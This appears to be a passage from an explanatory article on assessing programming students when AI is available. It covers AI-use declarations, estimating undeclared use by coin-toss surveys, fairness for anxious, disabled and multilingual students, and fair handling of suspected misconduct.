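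SocietyByte's *Teaching Programming with AI*, by a lecturer at Bern University of Applied Sciences, proposes a more informative, five-line declaration. Students state the problem in their own words, then say what they delegated to AI, what was wrong with the result, what change they asked for and how they checked it. For the sorting function, a student might write that the model put undated records first, that she asked for them to go last, and that she tested this with two such records. The teacher can then ask her about those choices in an oral check, although a model can write the five lines too.

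Teachers at the workshop who collected declarations and chat logs said they didn't grade them. They had seen students leave out some uses, report only the harmless ones, or declare no use at all to avoid writing the details. A false declaration can also be an honest mistake, since some students didn't realise that the generated answer above their search results came from AI.

These are anecdotes, and good figures are hard to get because teachers usually have nothing to check students' declarations against. In one Utah course, 27 of 92 students said AI had written code for them. Nobody can check that against the course's editor logs, because some of the pasted code may have been the students' own.

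A course could estimate how many students make false declarations without identifying anyone. Each student would secretly toss a coin, answer "yes" if it came up heads, and otherwise say truthfully whether they had used AI on the last assignment. If 65 per cent answered "yes", about 50 points would come from students who tossed heads. The other 15 points would come from the half of the class who tossed tails, so about 30 per cent of students had used AI. If 10 per cent had declared it, roughly two thirds of the users had not. The estimate is rough in a small class, and it assumes that students follow the instructions.

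Some teachers who allow AI set much larger tasks. One gave students about half of a real commercial system to build, more than they could finish, and spent ten minutes of each class negotiating what to leave out. He concluded that he had really been teaching them to break a problem into parts. Such tasks can take a long time to mark, and better models soon make them easier. One facilitator estimated that an assignment designed to resist AI stays effective for about a semester.

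### Anxiety, disability, language and paid tools

Supervised exams and interviews put more pressure on students than homework does. An instructor in *To Police or to Guide* had experienced test anxiety but considered it a necessary downside of reliable assessment. Teachers can reduce this pressure. Workshop participants suggested retakes and open-book exams, and one participant allows unlimited paper notes but sets questions that the notes can't answer directly. Practice seems to help with oral exams. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites courses with hundreds of students where stress fell after the first oral exam, which is a good reason not to count the first one toward the grade.

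The Utah researchers didn't study how interviews affect anxious or disabled students. A student who stammers, or who needs time to process a question, may understand the code and still do badly in a ten-minute interview. Typed answers would suit some of these students better, but others may need to speak because they can't type quickly. At Bar-Ilan, the system automatically gave extra time to students entitled to it, so they didn't have to ask at the exam.

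Bar-Ilan's students could also choose between Hebrew and English, and 22 of the 247 took at least one exam in English. One student won an appeal because switching between the two languages had garbled an answer. Courses that can't offer a choice of language can at least instruct examiners to mark the explanation and ignore the grammar.

Paid AI tools create a different kind of unfairness: if one student has a better coding agent than another, a project mark partly measures what each can afford. SocietyByte recommends giving everyone the same approved tools, or an equivalent alternative, for graded work. Students could still secretly use a better tool, so it also helps to give more marks for explaining and testing the program and fewer for its polish. Some students refuse to use AI for ethical, environmental or privacy reasons, and they need a task they can complete without it.

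### Handling a suspected case

If a beginner's homework contains inline functions, which the course hasn't taught, the teacher should first check what the course's written rules allowed when the student did the work. If the rules didn't cover the case or were unclear, the sensible response is to clarify them for everyone.

If the rules banned AI, the teacher should save the submission, its earlier versions and the assignment sheet, then look for evidence for and against the suspicion that the student used it. A student who uses a feature the course hasn't taught may have programmed before or learnt it from a video. Code the student wrote under supervision is especially useful for comparison. An AI detector's result adds little, since these tools often flag code written by people.

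The next step is a meeting. The teacher should tell the student beforehand what it is about, show them the evidence, let them bring someone, and make the same adjustments for disability or language as in an exam. A second member of staff should attend and take notes. Open questions work better than an accusation. The teacher can ask how the student started, why they chose an inline function, and how they would change the program to handle a new case. The teacher should also let the student show drafts, saved versions or an editor log.

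A student's poor explanation of their code is only weak evidence that they generated it with AI. Sarne and colleagues cite research from before ChatGPT in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain them. If 70 per cent of students who generated their code also struggled, struggling would be about 2.1 times as common among them as among students who wrote their own. In a course where one submission in five is generated, a poor explanation would then raise the probability that the code was generated from 20 to about 34 per cent. A specific contradiction is stronger evidence. One workshop participant asked a student which key had produced the emoji in their code and got no answer. The student had probably copied something, but possibly from a website.

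If the evidence still points to misconduct, someone other than the teacher should decide the case. That person should hear the student's account and give written reasons, and the student should be able to appeal. Until the case is decided, the mark should depend only on the normal marking scheme. The Bar-Ilan system similarly leaves doubts about authorship out of the grade and sends them to staff.

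Some workshop participants suggested that when a teacher can't prove misconduct, the code should count for less and the oral exam for more. That is fair if the course announces those weights to everyone at the start, but changing them only for a suspected student punishes that student without proof.
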